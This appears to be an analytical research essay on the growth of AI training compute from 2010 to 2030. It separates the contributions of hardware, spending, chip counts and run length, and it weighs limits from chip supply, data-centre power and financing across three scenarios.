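OpenAI also found that booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on training compute. This is consistent with researchers spending roughly the same amount on each experiment, with compute growing mainly because computers got faster.

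### From a few chips to hundreds

The compute used to train the largest models grew 6.7x a year between 2010 and 2018, or about four-million-fold in total. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses a growth rate of 1.32x a year for GPU price-performance, which gives only a ninefold gain over eight years.

Spending could grow so fast because it started from almost nothing. On Epoch AI's trend line, the computing for a typical notable system cost about two cents in 2009 and $80,000 in 2022. Epoch AI suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computers already available, which it calls a "compute overhang". Developers could therefore scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP, which required large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation.

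Two one-time hardware gains could make the ninefold figure too low. One is the move from ordinary processors to GPUs. According to OpenAI, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning before 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues point to neural networks trained on GPUs as early as 2006 and argue that the practice was common for large models by 2010. If they are right, most of the gain came before this period. Even a full tenfold gain within the period would account for only 15% of the growth.

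The other is the arrival of matrix units and 16-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* credits with a tenfold increase in speed over 32-bit arithmetic. That would also account for at most 15% of the growth, and probably much less, because NVIDIA's first chip with matrix units cost more than its predecessor and came out in 2017, too late for most of the period's models to use. The table's upper figure for 2010–2018 is based on the whole tenfold gain at no extra cost. Adding a tenfold gain from GPUs would raise hardware's share to 45%.

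OpenAI's worked examples show what made up the remainder. They give the chips and training time for several systems, and each chip's ordinary 32-bit speed. All the systems ran on GPUs, so neither of the one-time gains is involved.

| From AlexNet (2012) to | Chips | Speed per chip | Days | Compute | Shares: chips; speed; days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, a translation model (2014) | 2 to 8 | 2.2x | 1.8x | 16x | 50%; 29%; 22% |
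| Xception, an image model (2016) | 2 to 60 | 5.4x | 5.5x | 880x | 50%; 25%; 25% |
| Neural Architecture Search (2016) | 2 to 800 | 2.7x | 5.1x | 5,400x | 70%; 11%; 19% |

Using more chips made the largest contribution in each case. OpenAI assumed 33% utilization for every run, so the comparison can't show whether utilization changed. Xception was trained on NVIDIA K80 cards, each of which holds two processors. Counting processors instead of cards raises the share for more chips from 50% to 60%.

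The last row also depends on what counts as one training run. Neural Architecture Search was a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. The networks could train separately, so spreading them over 800 chips was much easier than dividing one large model.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

The best-known growth rate from these years is much higher than 6.7x. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 11x a year. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase over the same period.

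OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, and less to custom hardware. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results it studied used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the largest used 10 to 100. Adding more GPUs brought diminishing returns until researchers learned to train with very large batches and turned to methods that split easily into separate jobs, such as architecture search.

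Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, separated the contributions of hardware and spending to OpenAI's trend in training compute. The cost of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so spending on the largest runs must have risen tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Hardware therefore accounted for only 8% to 24% of the growth rate. Carey concluded that if the trend continued, one experiment would cost $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, within five or six years, so the trend could not last much longer.

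The 3.4-month doubling ended sooner than that. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. If the trend had continued, a run in July 2025 would have taken about 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 50,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that run would have cost $26 trillion.

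OpenAI calculated the trend in its data correctly. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar trend in their own set of 31 systems, with training compute doubling every 3.7 months over the same years. They suggest that OpenAI had mixed two groups of models. For most models, compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. In late 2015, large companies began training a few models with a hundred times as much compute, and compute for this group then grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months. Fitting one line to both groups makes this one-time jump in compute look like steady, very fast growth.

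Sevilla and colleagues offer several reasons for the slower growth of the large models, including budget limits, the difficulty of building large clusters and the global chip shortage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also pointed to cost and a limited supply of chips. The global shortage began in 2020, too late to have caused a slowdown that started around 2018, so budget limits and the difficulty of building large clusters fit the timing better.

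The 300,000-fold figure also depends heavily on how much of AlphaGo Zero's computation counts as training. Carey put its compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, apparently because it leaves out the simulated games. With Epoch AI's figure, training compute rose only about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, or 4.2x a year instead of 12x.

Its cost is just as uncertain. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated that the final run cost $1.5 million, while Carey calculated that it would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices. Using the higher estimate instead of the lower one multiplies the annual growth factor for spending since AlexNet by almost 1.9.

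### Since 2018

From 2018, more chips and longer training runs accounted for nearly three-quarters of the growth in compute, and faster chips accounted for the rest. Performance per dollar grew about as fast as before. Compute growth therefore slowed from 6.7x to 4.2x a year almost entirely because the growth not explained by performance per dollar fell, from between 3.8x and 5.1x a year to about 3x.

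Since 2023, unlike in earlier years, the main source of growth has alternated between hardware and spending. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly chip sales show this most clearly. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, the computing power sold per quarter rose 7.6-fold. Spending rose 7.1-fold as companies built ever larger clusters of H100s, while performance per dollar rose only 6%.

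Over the next six quarters, computing power sold rose another 5.3-fold. Spending rose 2.2-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold, as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Hardware's share of the growth rose to 52%, from 3% in the previous period. It would be 46% if the GB300 were counted at the GB200's speed, which is fairer for 16-bit and 8-bit training.

Known training runs, such as those for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, cover only the H100 phase of this alternation. No known run on Blackwell chips has used more compute than Grok 4, so the gain in performance per dollar appears in chip sales and data centres but not yet in the record for training compute.

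GPT-4 and Grok 4 are too poorly documented for a reliable split between hardware and spending. Based on chip prices, the H100 offered 1.3 to 1.4 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, which would make hardware's share of the growth about 10%. Published cost estimates imply that compute per dollar rose 1.9-fold. If Grok 4's estimated cost is actually a rental price and GPT-4's is calculated the same way, the rise is 3.8-fold and hardware's share is 42%.

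### How averages and boundaries change the shares

Hardware's share was 25% over the 11 quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025. That is close to its share since 2018, but neither half of the period had a share near 25%. Any average over a few years has this problem, because performance per dollar rises mostly when buyers move to a new generation of chips. Growth of 1.4x a year for four years gives the same total as two flat years followed by two in which performance per dollar nearly doubles each year. In the second case, a forecaster who looked at only the first or last two years would expect either no improvement from hardware or far too much.

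Moving a boundary by a few months can therefore move much of a step from one period to another. If the first period of chip sales ended in the fourth quarter of 2024 instead of the second quarter, it would include the first Blackwell sales, and hardware's share would rise from 3% to 13%.

The choice of end date affects total growth just as much. CSET notes that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the landmark 2012 model. Measured from AlexNet to GPT-3, that is growth of 5.7x a year, less than half the rate from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero based on OpenAI's figures. Compute grew 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, but if there were no larger training run by December 2026, the rate measured to that date would be 2.3x.

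The choice of start and end dates affects growth estimates less when a period is long and includes many models. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022 and every 5.7 months from 2012, so the estimate barely depends on which year is chosen as the start of the deep learning era. Estimates based on few models are much less certain. The seven record-setting systems in their data from 2009 to 2016 give growth of 3.2x a year, with a 95% interval from 2x to 15x.

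The 2018 boundary is uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate for the date of the slowdown ranges from October 2016 to August 2019. Its preferred model allows a change in the growth rate but not a sudden jump in the level of compute, and gives growth of 4.2x a year after the break. If the level can also jump, growth is 4.8x a year. If only the rate can change but the AlphaGo systems are included, growth is 3.3x a year. With performance per dollar growing 1.39x a year, hardware's share would be 21% if compute grew 4.8x a year and 28% if it grew 3.3x.

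The choice of models can affect these shares more than the choice of dates. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, the cost of all notable systems grew 2.8x a year from September 2015 to 2022, while the cost of unusually large ones grew 1.6x. The hardware trend was the same for both groups, but hardware accounts for 21% of compute growth among all notable systems and 38% among the unusually large ones. Much of the difference comes from the two expensive AlphaGo systems of 2017.

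## How much room each factor has left

Some sources of compute growth will run out, because a run can last only so long and a chip can't exceed its peak speed. Months of growth are a convenient unit for what is left. If a factor can still multiply compute by R, and frontier compute grows 4.17x a year, then

**months of growth = 12 × ln R ÷ ln 4.17**

| Source of growth | Most it can still add | Months of growth |
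|---|---|---|
| Longer runs: 8.6 months instead of 100 days | 2.6x | 8.0 |
| Higher utilization: 60% instead of 35% | 1.7x | 4.5 |
| Newer chips: no adoption lag instead of 21 months | 1.8x | 4.9 |
| Shorter numbers: 4-bit instead of 16-bit | 1.6x | 3.9 |
| All four | 12.7x | 21 |

Together they amount to less than two years of growth. Even that estimate is generous, because no developer can cut the adoption lag to zero and the 1.6x figure comes from one NVIDIA test on a small model. Shorter number formats also tend to lower utilization, so developers are unlikely to get both gains in full.

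After that, compute can grow only through faster chips and more chips. At their past rates, these multiply compute by 1.41 × 1.69 = 2.4 a year, or about 77 times over five years, compared with about 1,260 times at 4.17x a year. Chip speed has no similar ceiling in sight, since EPRI expects that physical limits on processors' energy efficiency won't constrain it for at least another decade. But there is also no sign that chip speed will grow much faster than it has.

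To keep compute growing 4.17x a year without longer runs or higher utilization, developers would have to use about 3.0x as many chips per run each year. The number of chips at the largest single site grew 2.2x a year from Colossus 1 in September 2024 to Colossus 2 in mid-2026, which is above the old trend of 1.69x but well below 3.0x.

### The supply of chips

The computing power behind the largest run depends on three things:

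**growth in the run's computing power = growth in world supply × growth in the developer's share of supply × growth in the run's share of the developer's chips**

Neither share can exceed 100%, so long-run growth depends only on supply. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If training runs used a constant share of supply, their compute would therefore also grow about 2.5x a year, close to the 2.4x from past trends in chips and their speed.

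Manufacturing has so far kept up better than expected. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that chip production was limited by advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Silicon wafers were plentiful, as the H100s planned for 2024 needed only about 5% of the capacity of one production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The study projected that production would grow 30% to 100% a year, enough for one developer to use about 100 million H100-equivalents in a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

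That projection assumes one run can get 26% of the world's AI chips, because the best-supplied company might hold a third of them and use 80% of its share for training. The median therefore implies a world stock of about 385 million H100-equivalents. The stock was 1.5 to 3.5 million at the start of 2024, and companies had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025. The stock would then need to grow only 2.1x a year to reach 385 million by the end of 2029. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, capacity grew 2.6x in the latest year.

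The leading developers also have room to increase their share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, and its median estimates for the five total 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Between 12 and 16 million were probably in operation worldwide, so the five used 38% to 51% of working capacity.

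This room could disappear quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together have 20% of the world's computing power quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, they reach 80% in three years. They would also have to persuade the owners of the computing power to let them use it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and all five have other uses for it.

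A developer can also give its largest run more of the chips it already has. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute for research and development. Half of those chips could do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if they ran at 20% of their 8-bit peak, about what NVIDIA achieved in tests on sparse models. That is six times the estimate for Grok 4, or 15 months of growth at 4.17x a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar figure, one to two more years of 5x growth. But OpenAI would have to stop nearly all its other research for those 100 days.

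### Sites and electricity

Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, which Epoch AI measures from the first land clearing to the date when the whole facility can draw a gigawatt. Some of these dates are based on estimates of cooling capacity that could be off by a factor of two. Still, a gigawatt site due to open by the end of 2028 has probably broken ground already or will soon, so the sites that matter for the next two years are mostly visible.

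Epoch AI expects three data center sites to set records for computing capacity. Google DeepMind's Goodnight site should reach 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Growth from Colossus 2's 1.5 million in November 2026 to Hyperion's 3.7 million would be 2.2x a year, compared with 3.3x in the recent past. At the old rate, the record would be about 6 million by January 2028.

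However, lists of planned sites have tended to be too low. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's list showed no new record between Colossus 2, at 1.1 million, and Goodnight, but Colossus 2 grew to 1.5 million within months. Epoch AI also once expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030. The new date could still slip, because Epoch AI's timeline has no chips running there before December 2026.

If Meta used its entire Hyperion data center for one training run, at 20% of its peak 8-bit throughput, it could do 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. If the compute used to train the largest model grows 4.17x a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2028. Even an 8.6-month run at Hyperion would fall slightly short of that, so staying on the trend into the second half of 2028 would probably require training across several large sites.

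Delays in getting electricity limit training sites more than its cost does. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that building power plants for a large training network would add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. Gas and solar plants can be ready in under two years, but new transmission lines typically take about ten years, power plants have recently waited five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. A company can avoid some of these delays by generating its own power on site, and it can draw less from each grid by spreading its training over several regions.

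### How long the money can last

The cost of the largest training run is growing by an estimated 2.4x to 3.5x a year. If it keeps growing at those rates from Grok 4's estimated $500 million in July 2025, it would reach between $40 billion and $260 billion by mid-2030.

So far, revenue has kept up with spending. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Epoch AI found that after each company's revenue first reached $1 billion, OpenAI's grew 3.4x a year and Anthropic's grew 10x a year, slowing to 7x from July 2025. At these rates, a cost that grows 3.5x a year hardly rises as a share of revenue.

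Revenue can't keep growing at those rates until 2030. OpenAI's revenue passed $25 billion a year in February 2026, and growth of 3.4x a year would take it to about $5 trillion by mid-2030, nearly 5% of the world's current output. The table shows how a company with $50 billion of annual revenue in mid-2026 would grow at slower rates.

| Revenue growth a year | Revenue in mid-2030 | Cost of the largest run, if it grows 2.4x a year | Cost, if it grows 3.5x a year |
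|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | $250 billion | 16% of revenue | 104% |
| 2x | $800 billion | 5% | 33% |
| 3x | $4,050 billion | 1% | 6% |

A successful company could afford growth of 2.4x a year if its revenue doubled annually. Growth of 3.5x a year is much harder to pay for, because the company would have to increase its revenue 2.7x a year for four years to keep the cost of a training run below a tenth of revenue.

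Capital spending on data centres and chips is a second limit, because it pays for the supply that all developers share. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts 2026 spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, some of which goes to leases, power contracts and upkeep rather than new computing power. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP, and was taking most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction.

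Capital spending by these companies has grown about 70% a year, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year. Together these give growth of 2.5x a year, the same as the growth in computing power sold. The supply trend therefore depends on spending continuing to rise 70% a year, which would turn $1 trillion into more than $8 trillion in four years, about 8% of today's world output. If spending levelled off, better chips alone would raise the computing power sold by only about 1.5x a year.

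Borrowing can postpone the problem. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for one Anthropic expansion, announced when the company's annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. They accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom partly guarantees, but wanted 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment.

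Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But lenders have so far relied heavily on guarantees from suppliers, and Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the Anthropic prices, 20 gigawatts would cost about $900 billion. Suppliers that could guarantee $30 billion may not be able to guarantee debt on that scale.

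More pessimistic forecasts put the turning point a little later. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050.

Epoch AI's article on lead times predicts an earlier and more gradual slowdown. Investors facing uncertain returns prefer to scale up in steps and check the results of each, and larger steps take longer. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to about 2035.

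The 2026 figures don't show this slowdown yet. The article started from 2.2x annual growth in OpenAI's compute spending, but OpenAI's plans for 2026 imply about 3x. The argument may still hold for later steps, because it relies most on chip factories, which no single developer has had to finance yet.

### Published forecasts and the record so far

Three forecasts for 2030 are specific enough to check. The last comes from the 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers and extrapolates that study's trends for leading clusters.

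| Forecast for 2030 | Assumed growth a year | Implied for 2026 | Observed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024: a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is feasible | Compute 4x | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by August | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, from 2025) |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025: 4 to 16 gigawatts per run | Compute 4.2x; efficiency 1.33x to 1.52x; run length 1.1x to 1.2x | 400 to 700 megawatts by December | Little over 100 megawatts for known runs |
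| Supercomputer study, 2025: 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts | Chips 1.6x; cost 1.9x; power 2.0x | 300,000 chips, $14 billion and 600 megawatts by June | 440,000 chips, about $20 billion and 1,300 megawatts (Colossus 2) |

The largest cluster has grown faster than forecast, while the largest training run appears to have grown more slowly. The supercomputer study projected a cluster of a million H100-equivalents in June 2027, and Colossus 2 passed that size a year early. No known training run has been larger than Grok 4's. Companies may have trained larger models without saying so, or they may be using their new chips for other work.

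The 2024 study examined what was possible rather than what companies would choose to do. It put the 2030 limit from power at 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, from chip production at 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, and from training data at 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³². Delays in communication between chips would matter only above about 3 × 10³⁰. Evidence since then mostly suggests that the power limit is higher than the study estimated. The study projected that the best-supplied company would have about 10 gigawatts for AI in 2030, while OpenAI's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

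But its estimate that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 gigawatts now looks too low. The calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B's 27 megawatts and assumed that chips would do eight times as much arithmetic per watt and runs would last three times as long. The largest runs have not become longer since 2023. If they stay at Llama's length, the same calculation gives 17 gigawatts.

EPRI and Epoch AI were more cautious about run length, but their higher rate for efficiency is doubtful. They assume that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles the arithmetic per watt within five years. In NVIDIA's tests on the GB200, the switch made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. With a gain of 1.3x instead of 2x, efficiency grows about 1.40x a year rather than 1.52x, so power demand rises faster for the same growth in compute. EPRI also did not model whether utilities could supply the power.

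Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise argues that the trends in compute, investment and energy can continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might break. None of these explains why the compute used in the largest known training run has not increased for over a year while investment and capacity grew rapidly.

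### What happens when runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI sees two possible results once training runs can't economically get any longer. Developers might keep compute on its trend by enlarging their clusters faster or spreading runs over more clusters. They might instead accept slower growth in compute, as they would have to if they were already buying every chip they could get. EPRI assumes faster-growing clusters at the top of its range and slower growth in compute at the bottom.

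The largest training runs have hardly lengthened since GPT-4. For the first two years, developers compensated partly by adding chips faster. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the number of chips grew 2.1x a year, compared with the long-run 1.69x. But a new chip generation contributed almost as much as the added chips, and new generations arrive only every few years.

After Grok 3, the largest sites kept growing fast, but the known training runs didn't use the extra capacity. Spare capacity alone is evidently not enough to keep training compute on its trend. Developers also have to expect more from a bigger run than from using the same chips for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers.

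### Three scenarios to 2030

Each scenario starts at the end of 2026 with a hypothetical run the size of Grok 4. The run uses 150,000 H100s at 39% utilization for 100 days, which gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Power starts at 1,500 watts per H100, and energy efficiency improves 1.34x a year. Hardware initially costs about $17,600 per H100-equivalent, based on the price of a GB200 rack, and performance per dollar improves 1.4x a year.

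| | Full pace | Old cluster trend | Chips go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per run, growth a year | 2.69x | 1.69x | 1.0x |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.41x | 1.41x |
| Run length | 1.1x | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| Utilization | 1.0x | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| **Training compute** | **4.17x** | **2.4x** | **1.4x** |
| Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Chips in that run | 7.9 million | 1.2 million | 150,000 |
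| H100-equivalents | 31 million | 4.8 million | 590,000 |
| Power | 14 gigawatts | 2.2 gigawatts | 0.3 gigawatts |
| Hardware price | $140 billion | $22 billion | $2.7 billion |

**Full pace** needs eight times Hyperion's planned capacity for one run. The world's chip factories could probably supply enough chips. Even if annual spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level, better chips would bring the world stock to about 400 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and the run would need less than a tenth of that.

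Power is a tighter limit. Epoch AI considers more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States plausible by 2030. A run that got 26% of 50 gigawatts would have 13 gigawatts, slightly less than this scenario needs. The developer would also need more data than all the text on the indexed web, which by the 2024 study's estimate would support a run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The rest would have to come from images, video, repeated data or model-generated text.

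The **old cluster trend** looks easy by comparison. Its final run needs only about 30% more computing power than Meta plans to have at Hyperion three years before that run, and the hardware costs about as much as Colossus 2's. A developer would slow to this rate by choice, or because it had to share its sites with customers and other research, not because the world had run out of chips or electricity.

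**Chips go elsewhere** needs no new sites, since Amazon's New Carlisle site already had more capacity in March 2026 than this run would use in 2030. A company could follow this path while its total compute quadrupled every year. Most of Anthropic's recent models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that leading companies can improve their models for a while without larger runs.

The known runs of 2025 and 2026 fit the third scenario best, but a single run on Colossus 2 could change that. Training on the whole cluster for 100 days, at 20% of its 8-bit peak, would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4 and return the largest run to the 4.17x trend in early 2027. If compute then grew only 2.4x a year, the largest run would still reach about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, nearly as much as at full pace, and would face the same shortage of power.
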